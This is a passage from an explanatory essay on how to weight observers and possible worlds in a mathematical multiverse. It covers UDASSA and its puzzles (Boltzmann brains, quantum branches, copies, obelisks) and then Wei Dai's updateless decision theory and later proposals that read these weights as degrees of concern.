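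Unlike UDASSA, his rule selects one shortest pair instead of adding up all of them. It also applies to an observer's whole record since birth, so the chosen program can forecast what comes next by continuing to run. The rule does not specify how much any experience counts.

### Finney's predictions

A few days after his first statement, Finney listed eight predictions. The first three are that our laws and initial conditions should have a fairly short program, that the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, and that no program that is much simpler should produce observers nearly as easily. The next three are that there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, vastly more conscious animals than humans, or vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today. The last two are that we should be surprised to find ourselves as miniaturised or speeded-up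 minds, which are harder to locate, and that we will almost never find ourselves in very unusual human moments, such as those of a million-year-old caveman.

Simple laws are the best supported of these, since physicists already describe most of what they observe with a few pages of equations. The size of the universe is harder to explain. If only one star in 3 × 10²² has observers, locating them takes 75 more bits than locating observers in a one-star universe. The one-star universe should therefore have most of the weight, unless it needs at least 75 more bits of laws and initial conditions to produce observers. It may well need them, because life could take a great many attempts to arise, but nobody can calculate whether it does.

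Astronomers could one day test the prediction about aliens. The prediction about animals depends on which animals are conscious, and if insects are, it has probably failed already. The prediction about future people is a form of the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that the human population will not stay large for long. Nobody now alive will be able to check it. All three predictions follow from almost any rule that treats you as a random draw and gives human, alien and animal moments similar weights, so confirming them would not favour the universal distribution in particular.

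### Copies and thick wires

In Finney's version, exact copies add weight. If someone makes an exact copy of you, and the pointer to the copy is as long as the pointer to the original, two programs output the same string and the string's weight doubles, from 2⁻¹³⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁹⁹ in the illustrative example.

But a pointer can also locate you before the copying and track you forward in time. It then needs one more bit to specify which copy to track. This gives two 301-bit pointers, with a total weight of 2 × 2⁻¹³⁰¹ = 2⁻¹³⁰⁰, so the copying adds no weight. Programs of both sorts exist, and the shorter sort dominates. Whether copies add weight therefore depends on how the shortest pointers work, which nobody knows.

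Christiano applied this to a simulated person on a computer two atoms thick. If someone splits the computer down the middle, two one-atom-thick computers run the same simulation. It would be strange if the split doubled the amount of experience, because the separation can be gradual and no step looks decisive. On Christiano's account, the number of copies doubles but each becomes harder to specify, and the two effects cancel. Put differently, pointers to both layers existed before the split, so the thick computer already counted twice.

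That implies that a simulation on a thick computer holds more experience than the same simulation on a thin one. Dai asked whether a simulated person should be indifferent between moving to a computer half as thick and taking a coin flip that might end the simulation. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares also doubts that thicker wires hold more experience, and thinks there is a decent chance that any number of identical copies adds nothing. His deeper objection is that UDASSA favors one of two intuitions without explaining why either was confused. A defender replied that he, too, would be shocked if doubling the thickness doubled the weight, and that for any computable trade-off between copies and weight, some universal machine implements it. UDASSA can then avoid the thick-wire result, but only by making the answer depend on the choice of machine.

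Others think hardware does matter. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) argues that a realistic digital emulation of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the biological original.

### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement. If the universe lasts forever after its stars have burned out, this will happen infinitely often, and some of the resulting brains will match yours exactly. Someone who simply counted brains would conclude that they are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

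Matolcsi argued in 2026 that UDASSA solves the Boltzmann brain problem. The wait for a brain to form by chance grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it, so writing down the date when it forms takes about as many bits as the brain has atoms, which is around 10²⁶. Because UDASSA gives exponentially less weight to experiences that take more bits to locate, Boltzmann brains would have practically no weight.

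A reader called Kaarel noticed a much shorter pointer, which locates the ordinary you and then adds an instruction to find the first place in the later chaos where the same brain occurs again. The instruction might take 20 bits, and its length doesn't depend on the wait. Your Boltzmann copy would then have about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the ordinary version's weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction but thinks the paradox is still largely resolved, since a factor of a million is plenty for practical purposes and you can do little for a brain that is about to dissolve.

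This result is weaker than it sounds because, as Kaarel pointed out, changing the machine can reverse a difference of about 20 bits. Some machines would therefore give more weight to the Boltzmann brain, and no observation could correct that weighting, because the two brains are in the same state.

### Quantum branches

Finney's biggest worry, which he credited to Dai, was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. The program for such a universe can be short, but the pointer must also specify a branch. If every two-way split adds one bit to the pointer, the pointer soon becomes longer than a full description of the brain state it locates. A program that spells out the brain state directly would then be shorter, and a many-worlds universe would add almost nothing to your weight.

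Finney found none of the possible solutions very attractive. One is that most branches somehow contain the same people. Another is that many-worlds is false and a short pseudo-random generator produces the apparent randomness, in which case its seed determined every accident of your ancestry before the Big Bang.

Matolcsi prefers to have each program describe a probability distribution over outputs instead of a single output, and to divide the program's weight among the outputs in proportion to their probabilities. A short program can then specify a random choice of branch by the quantum rule, and the branches together keep the program's full weight. You would no longer need a hidden generator to explain why your history looks random. An arbitrary-looking constant of nature would be unsurprising for the same reason.

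This is less of a change than it appears, since a program that reads extra random bits from its input already does the same job. It also shows where Finney's calculation went wrong. Branches that differ only in what happened to some distant atom contain the same observer-moment, so their contributions add up. You only have to specify the random events that affected your brain state, and on average those can't take more bits than the brain state itself. Physics also excludes most brain-sized strings of bits. If this saves more bits than the 1,300 needed to specify the laws and pointer, the physical program still needs fewer bits than spelling out the state directly.

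Under the quantum rule, a branch's probability is the square of a number called its amplitude. Christiano hoped to derive this rule by counting the ways to specify an observer-moment, and said he would tentatively reject this kind of mathematical multiverse if that failed. Writing the rule into the program makes the theory fit quantum mechanics but doesn't explain the rule.

The change also affects the argument that you are not a Boltzmann brain. A short program can pick a random date from an extremely long stretch of time, so the far future as a whole keeps a fair amount of weight. The argument then relies on the fact that you see an orderly world, while nearly all Boltzmann brains experience noise.

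### What to expect next

Dai objected that UDASSA gives no probabilities for what will happen to you. Suppose someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. Should you expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2, because the first copying was an even split, or 1/3, because three people exist at the end? UDASSA gives each of the three a weight, but nothing in it links your present moment to any of theirs. Dai thought a strict adherent should deny that anyone remains the same person over time, and choose between distributions over moments without connecting the moments to each other.

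*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) builds a theory on the chance that an observer in state *x* will be in state *y* next. A state is a finite string of bits that encodes everything the observer remembers and currently observes. The chance is high when *y* is easy to compress given *x*. Müller assumes no external world, but proves that in the long run an observer's experience will look as if it came from one with simple, computable, probabilistic laws.

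The number of Boltzmann brains doesn't matter here, because the chances of what you experience next depend only on your present state. In the later *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), Müller infers that what you should expect can't depend on whether a planet or random radiation "actually" surrounds you. The theory also gives a definite chance of waking up in a simulation after someone scans your brain, although estimating it requires knowing the complexity of the simulated states. Müller gets these answers by postulating the link between moments, so someone who doubts that there are facts about who you will become has no reason to accept the answers.

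### Which pointer is the shortest?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone can work out what UDASSA implies. The two-part program is a guess, because the shortest program for your brain state might mix the universe and the pointer, or compress the state in a way nobody has thought of. Even if there are two parts, the shortest pointer could use an observer's position, causal structure or nearness to a landmark, and each would give more weight to different people.

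Carlsmith uses a bet to show why such advantages are a problem. You wake up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any other waking. If the pointer uses the room number in binary, 1 or 10, and each extra symbol cuts the weight to a third (as on a machine with three input symbols), you should be 75 per cent confident that you are in room 1. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected gain of $5, so it looks worth taking. But if you take it at both wakings, you are certain to lose $40 overall.

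Carlsmith admits that the example is a caricature, since room numbers are unlikely to matter. The wiki page *UDASSA* describes a more ordinary version, in which a person's weight rises and falls as they move towards or away from some natural reference point, although nothing feels different to them. Defenders can answer that in an infinite universe, every theory must weight some people unequally. Carlsmith grants this and considers the ability to handle infinities the best argument for the approach. But that ability doesn't explain why two people in neighbouring rooms should count differently.

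He also wonders why we aren't quarks, which seem much easier to specify in the language of physics than observers are. Finney had answered a similar question about tables and the number 3 by saying that we should compare ourselves only with patterns similar to us in nature and complexity. This restriction is sensible, but it has to come from outside the universal distribution.

### Obelisks and printed worlds

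If the weight of a moment depends on how easy it is to point to, people can increase their weight by making themselves easier to find. Matolcsi imagines a civilisation that builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe and holds a party around it. "Next to the largest obelisk" is a very short pointer, so the party has enormous weight. Other civilisations would have the same incentive, and all of them might put their resources into a race that only one can win. Matolcsi means the obelisk as a joke, and expects that a real race would involve something like computing very late digits of π. He finds it suspicious that a theory would give civilisations a reason to do this, and stranger still that a building project could change how real something is.

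In his other case, which involves no race, people design an ideal world with unlimited time and resources, and write a program for it that includes scans of their own brains. The program is so long that the world has almost no weight, and no computer in our finite universe could run it to the end. So they print the program and put up copies across the galaxies. A short program can now generate our universe, find its most common text and run that text as a program. The ideal world therefore gains a great deal of weight, even though nobody in our universe ran its program.

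Matolcsi doesn't think the speed prior would prevent either case. The prior penalizes only the logarithm of running time, so doubling the time adds about one bit. Aliens who lived 6 billion years after the Big Bang would have roughly a one-bit advantage over us, which a bigger obelisk could easily outweigh. In Schmidhuber's formula, each bit saved on the pointer quadruples the weight, so the incentive to build is stronger than without the speed prior. The penalty also barely affects the printed world, because its inhabitants can start their happy lives soon after the text goes up, and reaching them takes little more computation than reaching the text.

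A reader objected that a search for the largest obelisk might have to run the universe very far into the future. Matolcsi replied that reaching a human on a small planet 13 billion years after the Big Bang already takes a vast computation. A computation penalty strong enough to rule out the obelisk might also count against that ordinary picture and favour theories on which the world began yesterday.

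## Weights as degrees of concern: updateless decision theory

Dai gave up UDASSA because he came to think it assigns weight to the wrong thing. He made the case in 2007 with a game. A mad scientist has destructively scanned your brain and now runs you in a simulation you can never leave. The scientist will support your family if you guess correctly whether a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, has landed on 0. If it has, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

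Suppose each face of the die comes up in one of ten universes. The universe with the 0 contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each. If every copy has the same weight (which UDASSA leaves open), the absolute self-selection assumption gives a probability of 0.91 that the die shows 0. Dai would still guess that it doesn't, because that guess gets his family supported in nine universes, while guessing 0 gets them supported in only one.

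### What is left of the 0.91

The game doesn't show that the probability of 0.91 is wrong. The captor supports one family per universe, however many copies answer. If each copy takes credit for an equal share of that support, guessing 0 is worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01, and guessing "not 0" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. This favours "not 0" by nine to one, the same ratio Dai gets, so someone who believes the 0.91 can make the same choice as Dai.

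Finney also argued that if the copies ran for days and became 91 different people, the idea that you were in the larger group would be compelling, yet you would still bet the other way for your family's sake. Ignoring a probability when you bet doesn't make it wrong. Dai agreed that the probability was appealing, but asked why anyone should bother with it if they end up ignoring it. Part of his objection holds, since the calculation above brings in a factor of 91 only to divide it out again.

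Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, noted that the answer depends on the family not being copied too. If the captor rewarded each copy separately, guessing 0 would earn 91 rewards and guessing "not 0" would earn nine. Dai's principle can handle this case because it counts outcomes, and the separate rewards would be additional outcomes. Dai thought the self-selection assumption seems natural because nobody has copied a mind, so the weight of your own moments has always been proportional to the weight of the outcomes you affect.

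In his companion post, Dai concluded that we don't need an objective measure. If choices depend on the weights of outcomes, nobody has to imagine drawing an observer at random, which is what the measure was needed for. The weights can instead express how much the chooser cares about each outcome, and they can differ from person to person. Dai admitted that this kind of rationality looks "very alien" and wasn't sure any human could practise it.

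### Choosing a policy for every world

Dai developed the idea into a decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program that receives a string of bits containing all its memories and sense data and returns an output. A world is a larger program that runs the agent as one of its parts. When the agent chooses an output for some input, it determines what it returns wherever that input occurs, in every world. It also determines the output of anything logically equivalent to it, such as an exact copy.

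McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the improved version, called UDT1.1, in which the agent picks the policy *f* with the highest expected utility:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over all *E*.

- *f* is a policy, which assigns an output to every input the agent might receive.
- *E* is a list of histories E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, one for each of the programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on that the agent cares about.
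- M(f, E) is the probability that all these programs would run exactly as *E* describes if the agent followed *f*. It comes from what Dai calls the agent's mathematical intuition, and for each *f* the probabilities add up to 1.
- U(E) is a number that measures how good the whole list of histories is.

M does not measure belief about which world is real, since *E* includes a history for every world. It covers only the agent's uncertainty about how the programs would run, which may be too hard to work out. The weights on worlds are inside U. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U has the form

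U(E) = w₁u(E₁) + w₂u(E₂) + w₃u(E₃) + …

where *u* measures how well a single world goes and each *w* is the weight of that world.

The die game has ten programs, one for each face, each with weight 1/10 because the die is fair. Let *u* be 1 if the captor supports the family and 0 if he doesn't. Every copy receives the same input, so there are only two policies to compare. The agent can work out the outcome of each, so for each policy M is 1 for one list of histories and 0 for the rest. Guessing 0 gives a weighted sum of 1/10, and guessing "not 0" gives 9/10. The program for face 0 runs the agent 91 times, but this doesn't affect the sum. If the captor rewarded each copy and the agent valued every reward equally, *u* would be 91 in that world, and guessing 0 would give 9.1 while guessing "not 0" would give 0.9.

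The agent chooses a whole policy because Dai's first version, which chose an output for each input separately, had trouble with coordination. Suppose two copies of the agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, each must choose A or B, and each gets $10 only if their choices differ. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either option. An agent that chooses a whole policy can pick one such as "A if 1, B if 2", which gets both copies the $10.

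### Why the agent does not update

The theory is called updateless because the agent never sets a world's weight to zero after an observation. This matters in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $100. On tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on heads.

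In Dai's version you start with $100. A policy of paying leaves you with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves you with $100 either way. But once you have seen heads, paying looks like a pure loss. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following the two most common decision theories refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. An updateless agent pays, because it still cares about the world where the coin landed tails.

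Ordinary updating works in most situations, and in those Dai's theory gives the same results. In another of his examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones. After one red ball, its best policy is to give the next ball a 4/9 chance of being red, the same probability it would get by updating. In the worlds where the first ball was white, the agent never receives the input "red", so its answer to that input makes no difference there. Those worlds therefore don't affect which answer is best, even though their weights stay the same.

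Dai suggested treating the Level IV multiverse as the default setting for a decision theory, because we can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist. We might also care about structures directly, in which case it wouldn't matter whether they exist physically. He left two large problems open: how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics, and how to translate vague human preferences into precise ones about mathematical objects.

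The formula also leaves the weights unspecified, and they can't all be equal. If a policy improved infinitely many worlds by the same amount and damaged infinitely many others, equal weights would give infinity minus infinity. Dai removes the need for an objective measure, but an agent that cares about infinitely many worlds still needs weights that keep the sum finite.

### Four readings of probability

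In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai described four views of what a weight on a possible world might mean, each of which he had at some point held or at least considered.

| Which worlds are real | What a weight measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Your belief about which one is real | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and lucky that it contains life |
| All of them | Your belief about which one you are in | Nothing favours one world in advance, but the weights can't all be equal |
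| All, to different degrees | How real the world is | We know nothing about what would set the degrees |
| All of them | How much you care about the world | The choice seems arbitrary, or becomes one more hard problem about values |

Any particular set of starting weights contains information, even though the weights are supposed to represent total ignorance before any observation. A universal distribution, for instance, depends on which universal machine someone chose, and Dai asked where that information came from. One possible answer is that evolution built useful expectations into our genes, but it could only have done so by something like learning from experience, which raises the same question about where that learning started.

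Dai leaned towards reading the weights as degrees of care because arbitrary weights are easiest to accept on that reading. We expect people to justify their beliefs, but not necessarily their values. This makes the reading convenient, and it would be a stronger argument if the alternatives really did require total ignorance.

The philosophers Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, treat weights as beliefs about where you are. They hold that some priors (starting beliefs) are more reasonable than others, largely because they are simpler. They see no merit in demanding unbiased priors, which are very hard to define. Even when such priors can be defined, people who start from them typically learn nothing from any finite amount of evidence.

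One of Dorr and Arntzenius's examples is an infinite road with a wall across it. Houses stand 100 metres apart to the west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Simple methods of counting the houses give different answers for how confident you should be that you live in the west. If you count the houses within a growing distance of any point, the western share approaches 100/101. If you instead add equal numbers of houses on each side, the share is 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging the simple methods, with more weight on the simpler ones. Equal weights would give about 0.75. Evidence then shifts the average towards whichever methods made your observations likely.

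Dorr and Arntzenius also reject the idea that worlds or observers have an objective weight for physicists to discover. Tegmark wrote in 2005 that there is some correct measure "that nature subscribes to". They reply that you could drop all your beliefs about which measure is correct without changing any of your other beliefs, so there is no need to posit such facts.

Dorr and Arntzenius's paper is about infinite universes in cosmology. One could extend their approach to computable worlds by averaging the universal distributions of different machines, but that requires a way to compare the machines' simplicity, and they doubt that simplicity has a single correct measure. They would accept some vagueness here. Their main advantage over Dai is that they can call a person's weights unreasonable, while he can only say that the person has unusual values.

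### Why not care only about pleasant worlds?

A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why, if the weights are up to us, anyone would give weight to a world that might kill them. It would be more pleasant to adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything works out.

The updateless decision theory formula deals with part of this. A world that goes well whatever you do adds the same amount to every policy's total, so caring about it never changes a decision. Worlds where wishful behaviour succeeds are harder to deal with. Suppose a lottery prize is worth a million times the price of a ticket. If you give worlds where your ticket wins more than about a millionth of the weight of worlds where it loses, buying a ticket gives a higher total than not buying one.

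Dai replied that people don't weigh worlds in this way. He asked the commenter to imagine a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real and that decisions depend on which ones you care about, and asked whether they would then put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, he argued, they already care more about simple worlds. He blamed wishful thinking on evolution, which gave us brains that reward us for expecting good things even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning.

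The commenter thought this was a good point but explained not buying tickets differently. Wishing had failed in the past, and the commenter expected to go on living in a world where it fails. That is a belief about what will happen, and the commenter admitted that it comes close to saying that only one simple world is real.

Dai's test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because someone who cares little about worlds where tickets win behaves just like someone who thinks tickets rarely win. The test also doesn't show that a person who cared only about the winning worlds would be making a mistake. Dai thinks moral arguments can still change what we value, but he concedes that they are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality.

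### Is simplicity what we care about?

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant went further than Dai in *Preferences without Existence* (2014), a dialogue in which one speaker finds the idea of existence meaningless. This speaker cares about all mathematically possible universes, but more about the simple ones. Weighting utility by simplicity leads to the same decisions as believing that simple universes are more likely to exist, so the speaker can act normally without any beliefs about which universes exist.

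Matolcsi agrees that weights express concern, but doubts that simplicity deserves special status. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he says he could just as well rank universes by how dramatic they are, giving half the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. He also suspects that simplicity appeals to us only because we have already seen how well simple physics works. If God spoke to you from a burning bush and explained that this was the most just of all worlds, it would seem strange to walk away because you had decided to care only about mathematically simple ones.

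A chosen weighting can also have exceptions. Matolcsi refuses to care much more about a civilisation just because it built the largest obelisk, or about a world just because people printed its program across the galaxies. He expects his considered values to include a "no shenanigans" clause, and does not think they have to be mathematically elegant.

His own proposal is Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). You list many ways of distributing concern over worlds and moments, give each distribution a share of your total concern, and cap how much value it can contribute. A distribution with a 2 per cent share can never provide more than 2 per cent of the total, even if its universe turns out to have a hundred times as many stars as you thought. The cap also blocks Pascal's wager, because a religion with a tiny share can't outweigh everything else, even if its promised reward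 is infinite.

Matolcsi starts with only about 0.1 per cent of his concern on mathematically simple worlds and the rest on unusual distributions, but argues that the simple worlds should still guide nearly everything he does. Because he sees an orderly world, he could affect the most dramatic unusual world only through some strange route, such as a deity there who made this world and will later pull people out of it. He gives such routes 0.1 per cent, then cuts that figure by three quarters because they are so contrived. The unusual distributions then account for 99.9% × 0.1% × ¼, or about 0.025 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for the simple worlds, which gives simple worlds 80 per cent of his influence. He raises this to about 99 per cent because he seems to live at a crucial time for ordinary worlds and has little idea what would help the others.

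This result depends heavily on using 0.1 per cent twice. If the strange routes got 1 per cent instead, the unusual distributions would have about 70 per cent of the influence at the first step. A reader asked why the two figures should be related. Matolcsi answered that both depend on how odd it is to give special value to simple physics, whether he or a deity does so. That makes a link plausible but doesn't show that the numbers are equal, and he says they are made up.

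He also tests the proposal on a puzzle about two theories that seem equally plausible at first. Each posits a million worlds with different values of a physical constant. On theory A all of them can support life, and on theory B only one can, though B doesn't predict which. If you simply count observers, finding yourself alive makes B about a million times less likely than A. Matolcsi gives separate shares of concern to inhabited worlds in general, to inhabited worlds if A is true and to inhabited worlds if B is true, in the ratio 10 to 1 to 1. Almost all the inhabited worlds in the general share belong to A, so he would bet on B as if it had a probability of 1/12.

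That is a more sensible answer than one in a million, but it depends on the ratio he picked. His general rule is only that two narrower distributions should together get less weight than the broader one they divide. If A and B get equal shares, that allows any figure below 25 per cent. Matolcsi calls this freedom a major drawback because he could keep adjusting the weights until he got the answer he wanted. He hopes that others who apply the framework to new puzzles will reach similar conclusions.

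### Concern does not explain simple laws

Tegmark wanted Level IV to help explain why we find the laws we do. If weights measure belief or degrees of reality, a weighting that favours simplicity makes it likely that an observer will see simple laws. If weights measure concern, this explanation fails, because caring less about some observers doesn't make them rarer. Suppose all worlds exist equally. They would then include worlds where observers with your exact memories are about to see the laws of physics fail, and a low weight would only mean that you care less about those observers.

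Another commenter under Dai's post illustrated the problem with a coin that had come up heads about half the time. The commenter asked whether reading probability as care meant giving up the idea that such regularities mean anything. Dai's theory does tell you how to use the regularity. Matolcsi, who treats learning as following one branch of a policy, gives the example of a policy of getting a sword if you have seen many dragons and not getting one if you haven't. Because the policy covers both cases, it can't explain why you have seen no dragons.

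If the laws of physics broke down tomorrow, someone who reads all weights as degrees of concern could say that they had planned for other worlds, but not that the breakdown was improbable. A defender could reply that what we observe needs no explanation, because every possible observation occurs somewhere and each observer sees what their own world contains. That reply is consistent, but it would apply equally well to an observer surrounded by chaos.
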